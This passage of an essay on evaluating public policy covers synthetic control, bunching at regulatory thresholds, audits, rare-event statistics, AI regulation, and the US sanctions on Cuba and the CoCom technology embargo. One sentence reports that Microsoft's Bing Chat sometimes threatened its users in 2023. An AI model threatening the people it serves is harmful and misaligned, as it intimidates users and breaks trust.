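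This method is called synthetic control, and the example shows its weak points. A two-year match could be luck, so researchers want a long record. The countries in the mix must also be unaffected by the ban. If B's laser industry is growing because the rival now buys from B, the prediction of 62 is too high and the ban looks more damaging than it was.

### Bunching below a threshold

Many rules apply only above a certain size, price or performance, which gives firms a reason to stay just below it. *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016) reviews a method that economists devised for taxes and have since used elsewhere. The researcher counts firms at each size, draws a smooth curve through the counts far from the threshold, and compares the curve with the actual counts near it. If a rule starts at 50 employees, and the curve predicts 100 firms with 49 employees but there are 160, about 60 are probably avoiding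 the rule.

French firms take on many legal duties at 50 employees, including setting up an elected works council to represent staff. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found unusually many firms with 49 employees and unusually few with slightly more. They used this pattern to estimate that the duties cost the equivalent of a 2.3 per cent tax on labour, and that the loss to the economy was 3.4 per cent of GDP, or 1.3 per cent if wages could fall freely.

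Those figures came from the employee numbers that firms declared on their tax returns. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, counted the employees again from payroll declarations, where errors bring heavy fines, and the cluster of firms at 49 disappeared. The share of firms that under-reported their workforce jumped from about 50 to 70 per cent at the threshold. Many firms had hired their fiftieth worker without declaring it. Garicano and colleagues report that their results hold up when they allow for evasion, but a cost estimate that assumes firms above the threshold obey the law is hard to trust when so many firms above it reported being below it.

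Bunching is still useful for checking what firms say about a rule. *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2023) studied American banks that kept their assets below the thresholds in the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform. It inferred costs that were substantial but significantly lower than those the banks reported. Nvidia similarly redesigned its chips for China to fit under the American limits. In both cases, the bunching shows that the rule matters to the firms, but not whether the rule does any good.

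### Compliance audits

An audit directly tests the middle of the chain, which is whether the firms that a rule covers obey it. Inspectors check a sample of those firms, and they need to choose it at random because visiting only the most suspicious firms would show little about the rest. If inspectors visit 50 randomly chosen exporters and find 5 breaking the ban, the best estimate is that 10 per cent of all exporters do so, but the true share could plausibly be from about 3 to 22 per cent. New York City's law on AI hiring tools instead uses "audit" to mean a test of the tool itself before an employer uses it.

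Administrative records can sometimes replace the inspectors. Askenazy and colleagues matched firms to reports of workplace elections and found that the share with an active works council, or at least an attempt to elect one, jumped from about 25 to 60 per cent when the declared workforce passed 49. So the legal duty took effect according to a headcount that employers chose to declare. Even the 60 per cent may overstate the law's effect, because a firm can hold the elections and then ignore the council. Sociologists use the term symbolic compliance for visible procedures that leave a firm's conduct unchanged.

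### No evidence of effect, and evidence of no effect

People often confuse failing to detect an effect with showing that there is none. Suppose one study estimates that a control raised research spending by 5 per cent, with a margin of error from −20 to +30, and another estimates 0.5 per cent, with a margin from −1 to +2. Researchers would call both results "not statistically significant", but the first is compatible with a large rise or a large fall, while the second rules out any large effect. Liu and colleagues found a rise of 49.1 per cent. Hayakawa and Yang's result would contradict a rise that large only if its margin of error excluded it, and even then the two studies concern different rules in different decades.

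Rare events make the problem worse. Suppose serious incidents with some product average four a year, and a new law halves the average to two. If the incidents are independent of one another, the number in a year follows the Poisson distribution:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!

Here k is the number of incidents and λ is the average. With λ = 2, the chance of three or fewer incidents is 0.135 × (1 + 2 + 2 + 1.33), or about 86 per cent. In the other 14 per cent of years there will be four or more, and newspapers may report that the law has achieved nothing. A useless law can also appear to work, because with the average still at four, two or fewer incidents will occur in about 24 per cent of years.

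Waiting longer makes it easier to tell whether the law worked, but the improvement is slow. The successful law would average 10 incidents over five years and the useless one 20. An investigator who calls the law a success at 14 or fewer will still be wrong about 8 per cent of the time if it works and about 10 per cent if it does not.

### Why AI policy is especially hard to evaluate

Rules for the most advanced AI systems cover few firms. If a threshold covers every leading developer, no similar developer is left for comparison, and a dozen firms are too few for bunching analysis or most statistical tests.

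A control on exports to one country can also change prices, suppliers and research budgets in many others, so the firms in the comparison group may have been affected too.

Governments often change rules before there are data on their effects. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, record that the European Union has already revised the timetable for several of its AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. President Biden's executive order on AI lasted from October 2023 to January 2025. When rules follow each other this quickly, it is hard to say which one caused a change. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) tracks how often programmers copied projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, in the weeks around four American policy dates between August 2022 and December 2024. It treats projects involving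 large language models as the affected group and all others as the comparison. But the first two dates were only about eight weeks apart, and OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the second. Interest in language models would have risen sharply even without export controls, so the two groups would not have moved in parallel.

Some outcomes are secret, because armies do not publish what they can do with AI and companies choose what to disclose about failures. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell point out in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong.

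Finally, some rules exist to prevent a disaster that has never happened. Suppose the chance of one is 2 per cent a year without the rule and zero with it. Ten years without a disaster are certain if the rule works, and about 82 per cent likely if it does nothing. The likelihood ratio, which Fairfield and Charman use to weigh evidence about motives, is only 1.2, so the ten years are almost no evidence that the rule works. Casper and colleagues make a similar point with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth.

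### What governments can do in advance

Most of the remedies have to be in place before a rule takes effect. Officials need to measure conditions beforehand, because they can rarely reconstruct a baseline later. They should also name their indicators in advance. Otherwise a control's supporters can point to whichever number improved and its critics to whichever got worse, as they could with the two measures of research at Entity List firms.

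Staggering a policy's start dates creates a comparison group. If a regulator draws lots among 40 firms, so that 20 must comply this January and the other 20 next January, the second group shows for a year what the first would have done without the rule. The British guidance recommends this kind of randomised timing for AI tools in government, and suggests difference-in-differences where a roll-out is gradual but not random. Staggering suits domestic regulation better than export controls, because a rival who knows that a ban is a year away will stockpile. For export controls, officials can still publish the products they considered but left out, for comparison, as the Bureau's 2006 draft did by accident.

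A review date obliges somebody to look at a policy's results. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends adaptive governance, in which institutions act on the best available evidence, state what they are unsure of, watch the outcomes and revise their controls. That is sensible, but institutions can easily put off revising the controls if no date is fixed. A sunset clause is stronger than a review date because the law lapses unless the legislature renews it.

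These techniques are not new, but governments still rarely use them. The OECD's *Unleashing the policy potential of rigorous impact evaluation and randomised trials* attributes this to technical and political barriers. An obvious political barrier is that an official who chose a measure for display gains nothing from a test it might fail.

### How much evidence should come first

If good evidence takes years, governments must decide how much of it to wait for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

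In 2024 the Stanford computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 others published a statement arguing that evidence of the risks should meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal policy". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar argument that year when he vetoed an AI safety bill, saying that regulation must be based on empirical evidence and science.

Casper and colleagues responded to the statement by arguing that such a standard favours whatever is already easy to measure. Companies disclose selectively, they said, laboratory tests predict social effects badly, and nobody has data on unprecedented harms. They also pointed out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation for years. They complained that five of the 17 signatories had industry ties that the statement did not disclose, which is a fair criticism but does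 not answer the statement's argument.

The main contribution of Casper and colleagues is to distinguish substantive regulation from process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, and limited evidence can be a good reason to postpone it. Process regulation governs how developers work, for example by requiring them to register large models, report incidents or let outsiders assess the risks. Limited evidence is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner, because these rules produce the missing information. Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures and argue that most would place little burden on developers.

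On this point the two sides have moved closer. Bommasani's group now also argues that policy should speed up the production of evidence, through testing before release, public disclosure and legal protection for outside researchers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, likewise treats producing more evidence as a task for policy. The remaining disagreement is mostly about substantive limits. Bommasani's group wants evidence of marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds beyond that of older tools such as search engines. Casper and colleagues fear that opponents of regulation will use such demands to delay it indefinitely.

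Process rules may be a riskier choice than Casper and colleagues suggest. French employers filed two sets of figures about the same workers, and only the set backed by heavy fines was reliable. A duty to report incidents could fail in the same way if nobody checks the reports. Casper and colleagues partly anticipate this, since they want courts and the public to be able to check the documents.

Who supplies the evidence also matters. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments on American AI policy, warns of information capture, in which regulated companies gain control of a decision through the volume and complexity of what they submit. Comments on the 2007 China rule prompted the review that removed 18 product categories.

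Both sides are mainly arguing about evidence that a danger exists. A government could have plenty of that evidence and still have none that a particular rule reduces the danger.

### Frameworks that score the text

Several research groups published tools for assessing AI policy in 2026, though the titles could give the mistaken impression that these tools measure what a policy achieved. Prabhakar and colleagues score the official policies of seven countries and the European Union, and tie each score to the provision that supports it. Their criteria include whether the responsible institutions are equipped to carry out their commitments, which bears slightly on enforcement. They state that the scores describe what a policy provides on paper and do not estimate enforcement success or outcomes.

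*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly a bill emphasises each of five aims: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. A legislator could use the tool to see that a bill sold as consumer protection is mostly about export controls. The tool does not measure whether the bill would work, so a law that nobody intends to enforce could get the same score as one with many inspectors.

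The third approach simulates a policy's effects. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) starts with short stories about AI harms, such as political manipulation, set about five years in the future. A language model rewrites each story as if certain policies were in force, and a model trained to match ordinary people's ratings scores both versions from 1 to 5 for severity and for the number of people affected. The benefit is a weighted sum of the two reductions. If severity falls from 4 to 3 and the number affected from 3 to 2.5, the benefit is 0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.5, or about 0.83. A search program then looks for combinations of policies with large benefits, low costs and public support. Political manipulation had 31 possible measures, which makes more than two billion combinations, far too many for a panel of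 people to read.

This is an easy way to decide which policies to test properly. But the policy works in the rewritten story because the language model wrote it that way, and no real firm had the chance to evade it or move abroad. Barnett and colleagues say their data reflect perceived rather than actual reductions in harm, and that policymakers would still have to measure actual reductions by the usual methods.

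## Economic sanctions and the US embargo on Cuba

Governments keep imposing economic sanctions although most fail. Whang points out that almost a third of the 170 cases since the First World War in one well-known dataset began in the 1990s. By then, scholars had been documenting for years how seldom sanctions worked. Some concluded that governments that impose sanctions must want something other than compliance. Whether that follows depends partly on how low the success rate is, and researchers disagree widely about it.

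### How often sanctions work

The economist Gary Hufbauer and colleagues compiled the dataset that Whang mentions. They score each case from 1 to 4 for how far the sender got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed. A case counts as a success if the two scores multiply to 9 or more, so one in which the sender got everything it wanted (4) but the sanctions helped only a little (2) scores 8 and fails. In the third edition of their book *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, 70 of 204 episodes, or 34 per cent, counted as successes. The rate was 51 per cent when the sender wanted a modest change of policy and 31 per cent when it wanted a change of regime.

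In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Robert Pape (1997) re-examined an earlier edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, which had found 40 successes in 115 cases. Pape counted a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demands, did so after the sender had threatened or imposed sanctions, and had no more credible reason for conceding. Five cases, or about 4 per cent, met these criteria. In 18 of the others, Pape thought that force had produced the outcome. Most of the gap between the two rates therefore comes from disagreement about what would have happened without sanctions. Walentek adds that coders also have to judge what the sender's true objective was.

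A third dataset, Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES), covers 1,412 cases and includes threats that the sender never carried out. Its coders record whether the target gave in fully or partly, the sender gave up, the two sides negotiated a settlement, or the dispute ended in stalemate. The success rate depends on whether negotiated settlements count as successes. Walentek reports that sanctions fail more often than they succeed in this dataset too.

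Counting threats as well as imposed sanctions matters because a target that expects to lose will often concede before sanctions begin. Suppose a sender threatens 100 governments, 30 give in before sanctions start, and 20 of the remaining 70 give in afterwards. Someone who studies only the imposed sanctions will find a success rate of 29 per cent, although the policy worked half the time. A government might therefore have an instrumental reason to carry out a threat even when it expects the target to resist, because doing so makes its next threat more believable.

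### Rhodesia and the effect of pressure

Galtung's 1967 article on Rhodesia, which established the word "expressive" in this debate, is also a classic account of how sanctions can backfire. As Whang quotes him, senders "may even contribute to exactly the opposite of what they hoped for". Galtung described a "naive" theory in which economic loss divides a country politically until its leaders have to give in. He thought the loss could instead unite people if they saw the sanctions as an attack on all of them and not only on their leaders, felt little sympathy for the sender, and believed that no alternative to their own cause was better. White Rhodesians met all three conditions. They learned to do without some goods, smuggled others and began to produce more domestically.

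Galtung was writing less than two years after Rhodesia's declaration of independence, too soon to judge the outcome. The white government gave way at the end of 1979, after a long guerrilla war and pressure from South Africa, its main outlet to the world. Hufbauer and Pape differ on how much sanctions contribute to outcomes of this kind. Sanctions do not always rally people round their leaders. Whang cites a 2005 study by Nikolay Marinov which found that economic pressure destabilises the leaders it targets.

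### Whether voters reward sanctions

Even if sanctions mostly fail abroad, a leader may gain from them at home. Whang tested this by combining monthly Gallup approval ratings for American presidents from January 1948 to December 1999 with a list of 168 sanctions, which fell in 130 of the 624 months. Because approval may also affect the decision to impose sanctions, Whang built two statistical models. In the backward-looking model, presidents respond to their approval in earlier months, and a sanction raised approval by an estimated 1.2 points in the following month. In the forward-looking model, presidents respond to the change in approval they expect, and the estimated gain was 3.3 points.

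Both gains were statistically significant but small compared with the typical monthly change in approval ratings of about 4 points. A more serious international crisis added about 4 points in the backward-looking model. How close an election was had no detectable effect on whether presidents imposed sanctions, which weakens the idea that they time sanctions for voters. The backward-looking model provided only weak evidence that low approval came before sanctions. Whang measured the gains only in the following month, and a gain that may fade within months cannot explain why a sanction lasts for decades.

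Walentek later repeated the test with a difference-in-differences design in *Experience Open to Interpretation* (2023) and found that presidents' approval did not rise after they imposed sanctions or fall after they failed to carry out a threat. However, presidents were more likely to carry out a threat after a period of low approval. Walentek concluded that presidents do try to win approval at home, "but the crowd is indifferent".

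One possible reason the results differ is that approval was already lower before presidents acted, as the 2024 version of *Experience Open to Interpretation* found. Suppose a president's approval is usually 54 per cent but falls to 50 in a bad month, the president imposes a sanction, and approval is 52 a month later. If it would have recovered to 52 anyway, the sanction had no effect but will appear to have added 2 points. Whang adjusted for the previous level of approval, but in the backward-looking model a president who starts 10 points lower recovers 0.8 points more in the next month, whatever caused the gap. If approval recovers faster than that after the dips before sanctions, the estimated effect of sanctions will include the extra recovery. The studies also used different lists of sanctions. Walentek used TIES, which includes many minor measures that few voters would have noticed,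 so the average might not show a real gain from the famous ones.

Even if Walentek is right, presidents may still act to win approval, because Walentek also suggests that they read ambiguous polls as confirming what they already believe. Their motive would then be expressive, but they would not gain the approval they expected. An embargo may also help a president a great deal without changing the national approval rating, if it matters intensely to a few hundred thousand voters in one state.

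### Why some sanctions last

Most failing sanctions end, and the ones that last for generations are exceptions. *Easier In Than Out* (Attia and Grauvogel, 2019) describes a dataset of 292 sanctions cases that were in force in 1990 or began later. Senders had lifted about 85 per cent of them by 2018, yet fewer than half ended because the target had made meaningful concessions.

Long-lasting sanctions are also a biased sample of all sanctions. Targets that give in tend to do so early, which ends the sanctions. If 40 of 100 targets give in within three years and the other 60 never do, every sanction still in force in the tenth year has failed, even though 40 of the original 100 worked.

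Han Dorussen and Jongryn Mo (2001), in *Ending Economic Sanctions*, argue that leaders deliberately make sanctions hard to end as a bargaining tactic. A leader can stir up voters, who will then punish any backing down (an audience cost), or let domestic firms profit from the restriction, knowing that they will fight to keep it. Both tactics make the leader's refusal to compromise more credible. But if the target's leader does the same, the two may be stuck with sanctions that both would like to end. In the Cuban case, American sugar growers and other foreign suppliers had reason to oppose restoring Cuba's share of the US market, because they had replaced Cuban sugar when the United States cut that share in 1960.

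A new leader has not made a predecessor's commitments, and may be able to lift that predecessor's sanctions with less political risk. Fiona McGillivray and Allan Stam's *Political Institutions, Coercive Diplomacy, and the Duration of Economic Sanctions* (2004) found that a change of leader in a non-democratic state affected how long sanctions lasted, but a change in a democracy did not. They argue that a new autocrat may depend on different supporters, whereas a new president answers to much the same electorate as the last one. Still, democracies sometimes change course under a new leader. Attia and Grauvogel mention that Barack Obama, within months of taking office in 2009, lifted sanctions on 44 countries that George W. Bush had punished for refusing to shield Americans from the International Criminal Court. Few voters cared about those sanctions, so lifting them carried little political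 risk.

Attia and Grauvogel put more weight on how officials design a measure. Only 5 per cent of American decisions to impose sanctions have an expiry date, about 10 per cent provide for a review, and more than a third state no clear objective. American sanctions last eight years on average, compared with six for those of the European Union. The United States may pick harder targets, so the comparison does not prove that a review clause would shorten a sanction. The European Union's arms embargo on China is a stronger example. It dates from 1989 and has almost no effect on sales today, but it stays in force without renewal, and lifting it would look like forgiveness.

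### Cuba from Eisenhower to Helms-Burton

The American embargo on Cuba began as a response to Fidel Castro's seizure of American property and his turn towards the Soviet Union. President Dwight Eisenhower banned most exports to Cuba in October 1960, exempting food and medicine, and in February 1962 John F. Kennedy extended the ban to nearly all trade. Mendoza (2026), in *66 Years of the Cuban Embargo*, dates the embargo from Eisenhower's order.

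For thirty years the Soviet Union replaced most of what Cuba had lost to the embargo. Soviet subsidies stopped in 1991, and Cuba's economy shrank by about a third between 1989 and 1993. The embargo could now do far more damage, although the Cuban alliance with Moscow that had justified it was over.

Congress tightened the embargo twice in the 1990s. The Cuban Democracy Act of 1992 barred the foreign subsidiaries of American companies from trading with Cuba and kept ships that had called there out of American ports for six months. The Helms-Burton Act of 1996 allowed Americans to sue foreign companies that used property the Cuban government had confiscated from them, though presidents suspended that right until 2019. The Act's most lasting effect was to turn the presidential orders and Treasury regulations behind the embargo, as they stood on 1 March 1996, into law. Congress later did the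 same with satellite controls.

Helms-Burton also sets the conditions for ending the embargo. The president may suspend it once Cuba has a transition government that has freed political prisoners, legalised political activity, dissolved the state security department and promised elections within 18 months. Neither Fidel Castro nor his brother Raúl may belong to that government. The embargo ends fully only when Cuba has an elected government.

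Florida politics explains much of the timing. Cuban exiles around Miami voted in large numbers and cared more about Cuba than most Americans did, and Florida was a large state that either party could win. Bill Clinton endorsed the 1992 bill in Miami while campaigning for president. George H. W. Bush, whose administration had at first resisted the bill, signed it in Miami on 23 October, eleven days before the election. Helms-Burton had stalled under Clinton's objections until February 1996, when Cuban fighters shot down two small planes belonging to an exile group and killed four people. Clinton signed it within three weeks and won Florida in that November's presidential election.

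### Easing and reversal

Presidents could still ease the embargo after codification because the regulations that Congress wrote into law let the Treasury license exceptions to the trade ban. Obama relied on this power in December 2014, when he announced a new policy and said that decades of isolation had not worked. Over the next two years his administration widened the categories of legal travel, raised the limits on money sent to relatives, restored diplomatic relations and removed Cuba from the list of state sponsors of terrorism. As Attia and Grauvogel note, Cuba had not become a representative democracy, which was the original goal. Some Cuban democracy activists protested that the easing put their work at risk.

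Obama announced the change six weeks after his last midterm elections, when he had no more campaigns of his own to run. Only Congress could lift the embargo itself, and it did not. A successor could undo by regulation most of what Obama had done by licence, and Donald Trump began to do so in June 2017, announcing it to an audience in Miami. Trump put Cuba back on the terrorism list in January 2021, days before leaving office. Joe Biden took it off in January 2025, and Trump restored it within a week. Trump reissued his 2017 memorandum on Cuba in June 2025, as Steptoe's *Beyond the Embargo* records.

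The policy became far harsher after American forces removed Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Venezuela had been Cuba's main source of oil, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's 'Maximum Pressure' Campaign on Cuba, Explained*. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy Toward Cuba* (2026) describes how Trump declared a national emergency over Cuba on 29 January and set up a system of tariffs on countries that supplied it with oil. Three nationwide blackouts followed in March. By October, CBS News' *U.S. embargo, sanctions on Cuba impacting power supplies, access to medicine* was reporting power cuts and difficulty getting medicine.

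Cuba entered talks with the United States and passed market reforms, which Washington had long demanded. At the end of June, Cuba's foreign minister complained that the reforms had changed nothing (ABC News, *Cuban official says talks with the US are at a standstill*, 2026). In August, Cuba's ambassador to the United Nations asked why Washington kept adding sanctions that blocked the private investment it wanted (AP, *Cuba says US sanctions are blocking its efforts to open the economy*, 2026). The United States tightened its rules on travel and banking at the end of September.

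On 4 December Trump said that Cuba would "soon be free" and that its government was constantly calling to ask for a deal. The same day, Cuba's president, Miguel Díaz-Canel, accused the United States of violating Cuban airspace, according to Europa Press' *Trump afirma que Cuba "pronto será libre"* (2026).

### The best case for the embargo

One can defend the embargo on instrumental grounds without claiming that it was ever likely to topple Castro by itself. In 1964 George Ball, the Under Secretary of State, listed narrower aims: reducing Cuba's ability to export revolution, showing Cubans that their government could not serve their interests, showing the rest of Latin America that communism had no future there, and making Cuba expensive for the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union did spend billions of dollars a year on Cuba by the 1980s. By Baldwin's reasoning, one should compare the embargo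 with the alternatives, which after the failed invasion of 1961 were another invasion or accepting a Soviet ally 90 miles from Florida.

Moscow might have heavily subsidised a close ally like Cuba even without the embargo, so the embargo may account for only part of the cost. Baldwin's comparison also weakened after 1991, when the United States could have lifted the embargo without helping a Soviet ally.

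Defenders of the embargo have a better argument in 2026, because Cuba has lost both of its patrons. Michael Bustamante, a historian at the University of Miami, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the administration may sense a chance to extract concessions that Cuba has never made. The reforms and the talks are some evidence for this. In May the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the pressure as a way to promote American security, human rights and a private sector free of government control. If Cuba's leaders fall, defenders will be able to say that keeping the embargo for six decades worked.

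It would still be hard to say what caused the fall. An academic quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Inside the Trump administration's efforts to pressure Cuba's communist regime out* says the economy was in crisis before the latest measures, with ageing power stations and enough domestic oil for less than half of the electricity Cuba needs. The loss of Venezuelan oil followed a military operation, not the embargo. There is no similar island without an embargo to compare Cuba with, and comparing Cuba's growth before and after January 2026 would mix the effects of the new sanctions with those of losing its main supplier.

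### The eight signs in Cuba

Each decision on the embargo has to be examined separately for signs of expressive and instrumental motives, because Eisenhower's officials, the Congress of 1996 and Trump's administration had different reasons to act.

The clearest evidence of the embargo's original motives comes from private records. In April 1960 Lester Mallory, a senior State Department official, wrote an internal memorandum proposing to deny Cuba money and supplies to bring about "hunger, desperation and overthrow of government". He wanted this done in a way "as adroit and inconspicuous as possible". Since an official who wanted a public display would not ask for it to be inconspicuous, the memorandum is close to smoking-gun evidence that Mallory's motive was instrumental. It makes the same motive likely among those who acted on similar advice, though Kennedy also had reasons to look tough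 on communism.

The most telling statement about 1996 comes from Clinton, who wrote in his memoirs that supporting Helms-Burton was "good election-year politics in Florida" but undermined any chance of trading the embargo for changes in Cuba in a second term. Fairfield and Charman would weigh such an awkward admission heavily, but it is weak evidence about the motives of the legislators who wrote the bill. Some of them, such as Lincoln Díaz-Balart of Miami, who pressed for codification, came from exile families and wanted Castro gone. Their votes were also good position-taking, and no sign can show whether a legislator voted from conviction or to please constituents who shared it.

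The embargo's aim has shifted from overthrowing Castro to containing Soviet influence and then to bringing about democracy. Officials pursuing a result might adapt in this way to new circumstances, but the shifts also meant they never had to admit that an aim had failed. The conditions for lifting the embargo, by contrast, are unusually precise. No Cuban government could meet them and stay in power, which fits an expressive motive but fits an attempt to remove that government just as well. *U.S.-Cuba Talks Stall Over Diaz-Canel's Ouster Condition, Reports The Atlantic* (Vasquez, October 2026) gives the same sticking point for the current talks. *Díaz-Canel quiere "acercamiento, cooperación y diálogo" con EE UU* (14ymedio, 2026) reports that Díaz-Canel says he wants dialogue, but without pressure or questions about Cuba's political system.

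Exemptions from the embargo mostly follow domestic interests. In 2000, with farm states lobbying for it, Congress allowed American farmers to sell food to Cuba for cash, and by 2008 they were selling about $700 million worth a year. Cuban Americans may still send relatives up to $1,000 a quarter, according to Alaco, a consultancy that tracks sanctions. Humanitarian concern could explain both exemptions, but both also ease pressure on the government the embargo is meant to strain.

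The United States has put a lot of effort into enforcing the embargo. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2007 that the Treasury had opened more investigations and imposed more penalties over Cuba since 2000 than over other sanctions, such as those on Iran, often for offences as small as buying Cuban cigars. This enforcement fell more on American travellers than on Cuba's income. ABC News' *US ramps up Cuba sanctions and detentions of Americans* (August 2026) described officials detaining Americans on their return from the island.

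The US closed gaps in its Cuba sanctions much faster in 2026 than it once had. American companies were allowed to sell to Cuba through foreign subsidiaries from 1975 until Congress closed that route 17 years later. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs, and Trump ended those on Cuba's oil suppliers the same day (Cohn, 2026). Ten weeks later a new order allowed the government to sanction foreigners who work in Cuba's energy, mining, defence or financial sectors (OFAC, *FAQ 1251*). The first sanctions under the order came six days later and targeted GAESA, the conglomerate through which the Cuban military runs much of the economy. This speed suggests that officials wanted more than publicity, which they had already received in January.

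The timing of US actions in 2026 is consistent with both instrumental and expressive motives. The oil order came within weeks of Maduro's removal, when Cuba had just become more vulnerable and the midterms were nine months away. But *Trump Proposes Sending Marco Rubio to Negotiate Deal with Cuba* (Marquez, 2026) reports that on 23 October, eleven days before the midterms, Trump told a Florida rally that once the war with Iran was over, an American ship would stop off the Cuban coast and Secretary of State Marco Rubio would go in to finish the deal. Florida is no longer a close state in presidential elections, so exiles' votes matter less to the national result than they did in 1996, though they matter more within the Republican Party. In *Trump tightens chokehold on Cuba*, Talcott (2026) describes the administration's strategy as waiting for the regime to fall, and doubts whether that will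 satisfy Florida Republicans.

The remaining sign is how officials respond to bad news. Counting it as evidence here would be circular, but such news has mattered little. The United Nations General Assembly has called for an end to the embargo 34 times. The October 2026 vote was 130 to 17 with 25 abstentions, down from 165 to 7 a year earlier and the weakest support in two decades (Global Issues, *Backing for UN call to end Cuba embargo falls to 20-year low*, 2026). When the UN human rights chief called in June for the sanctions to end because they were endangering lives, the White House replied that Cuba's leaders should make a deal before it was too late (Alvarez, *US Warns Cuban Regime*, 2026).

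Even the embargo's one regular review has become a formality. The embargo rests partly on the Trading With the Enemy Act, which the president must renew for Cuba every year. Trump did so on 20 August 2026, extending it to September 2027 (Colon, 2026, *Trump Extends Key Sanction Authority on Cuba for Another Year*). He cited the national interest, as all his predecessors had (14ymedio, 2026, *El canciller cubano califica de "política genocida" la renovación del embargo*). Obama signed the renewal too, during his opening to Cuba, partly because the same law supported his power to grant licences.

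In November Trump said he wanted to "get Cuba done" before leaving office in 2029, while traders on the prediction market Kalshi put the chance of a deal at 12 per cent (Fonseca, 2026, *Trump Puts a Timeline on Cuba Action*). A deal that left the Communist Party in power would not meet the Helms-Burton Act's conditions for ending the embargo. Trump could license much trade under the act, as Obama did, but only Congress could end the embargo, and the next president could withdraw the licences.

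## CoCom: the Cold War embargo on technology for the Soviet bloc

Unlike its embargo on Cuba, which the United States has kept up almost alone, its technology embargo on the Soviet bloc needed partners, because Soviet buyers could get much of the same technology from Western Europe or Japan. From 1950 to 1994 the partners worked through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom, which agreed on lists of goods to withhold from communist states. Several members stayed in the committee even though they doubted that the embargo did the Soviet Union much harm. CoCom is therefore a good case for asking whether governments keep a restriction to hold an alliance together.

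### Lists, exceptions and vetoes

CoCom started work in Paris on 1 January 1950 with seven members and had 17 by 1989, including Japan and most of NATO. It was a gentlemen's agreement without a treaty, and each government enforced the embargo lists through its own laws. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, described the system in *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter of its report *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979). The members kept their work secret, partly because publicity might have forced some to leave. West German officials thought a formal treaty would oblige governments to defend the embargo in their parliaments. Italy, where the Communist Party had won almost a third of the vote, was especially reluctant to admit its membership.

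CoCom's members kept separate lists of weapons, nuclear materials and industrial goods, and argued mostly about the industrial list, which covered goods with both civilian and military uses, such as jet engines, computers and air traffic control equipment. They embargoed some of these goods outright and allowed exports of others in fixed quantities. Firms could sell the rest if the exporting government monitored how the buyer used them. The embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, and had shrunk to 149 by March 1976.

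A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item could ask its government to request a one-time exception from the committee, which every member had to approve. A government whose request was refused could still declare that its national interest required the sale, but this happened only about a dozen times in thirty years. More often, governments avoided bringing awkward cases to the committee, as Britain did when it first proposed to sell Harrier jets to China.

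In 1977 CoCom's members considered 1,087 requests for exceptions to the embargo and refused 31, or about 3 per cent. The United States objected to 30 of those 31, but the committee refused none of the 419 American requests. The veto may still have had an effect, since firms rarely apply when they expect to lose, and the US government screened American requests before submitting them. But the value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, and the United States, despite its reputation as the strictest member, was requesting more exceptions than any other country.

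### Why the members disagreed

The West German, French and Japanese officials whom OTA interviewed all accepted that nobody should sell weapons to the Soviet Union. They disagreed with Washington about goods that also had civilian uses, partly for commercial reasons. Trade with the communist world was about 4 per cent of American foreign trade in 1978. West Germany supplied nearly a third of the machinery the Soviet Union bought from the West, Japan about a fifth and the United States less than a tenth, so a longer embargo list would cost the other members more. Many Europeans also thought that trade made relations with Moscow calmer, and that an embargo would push the Soviet Union to become self-sufficient.

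Another reason was that American officials kept widening their idea of what was strategic. Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, describe the Bucy Report of 1976, which advised the Pentagon to worry less about products and more about the knowledge needed to design and make them. On that view, even ordinary office computers should be controlled, because they would accustom Soviet workers to advanced technology. European governments replied that their laws let them control equipment but not know-how, and that nobody could separate the two in practice.

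The United States and its allies also suspected each other of using the embargo to win business. In July 1978 President Carter refused the American firm Sperry-Univac a licence to sell a computer to the Soviet news agency TASS, then reversed the decision in April 1979. Although the contract went to a French firm, European officials took the episode as a sign that Washington used licences to hold off competitors. American executives, in turn, believed that French, Japanese and West German firms evaded the rules with their governments' help. OTA found that the evidence for such charges was mostly anecdotal.

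### What officials knew about its effects

American intelligence agencies doubted early on that a broad embargo achieved much. In March 1954 they estimated the effects of limiting Western controls to arms, nuclear goods and a short list of advanced or scarce items (State Department, *Consequences of a Relaxation of Non-Communist Controls on Trade*, 1954). They thought the existing controls had slowed the bloc at first, but that its planners had since found substitutes or built their own factories. They expected relaxation to raise the output of the European part of the bloc by between a quarter and a half of 1 per cent, and thought the increase in its military potential would almost certainly be small.

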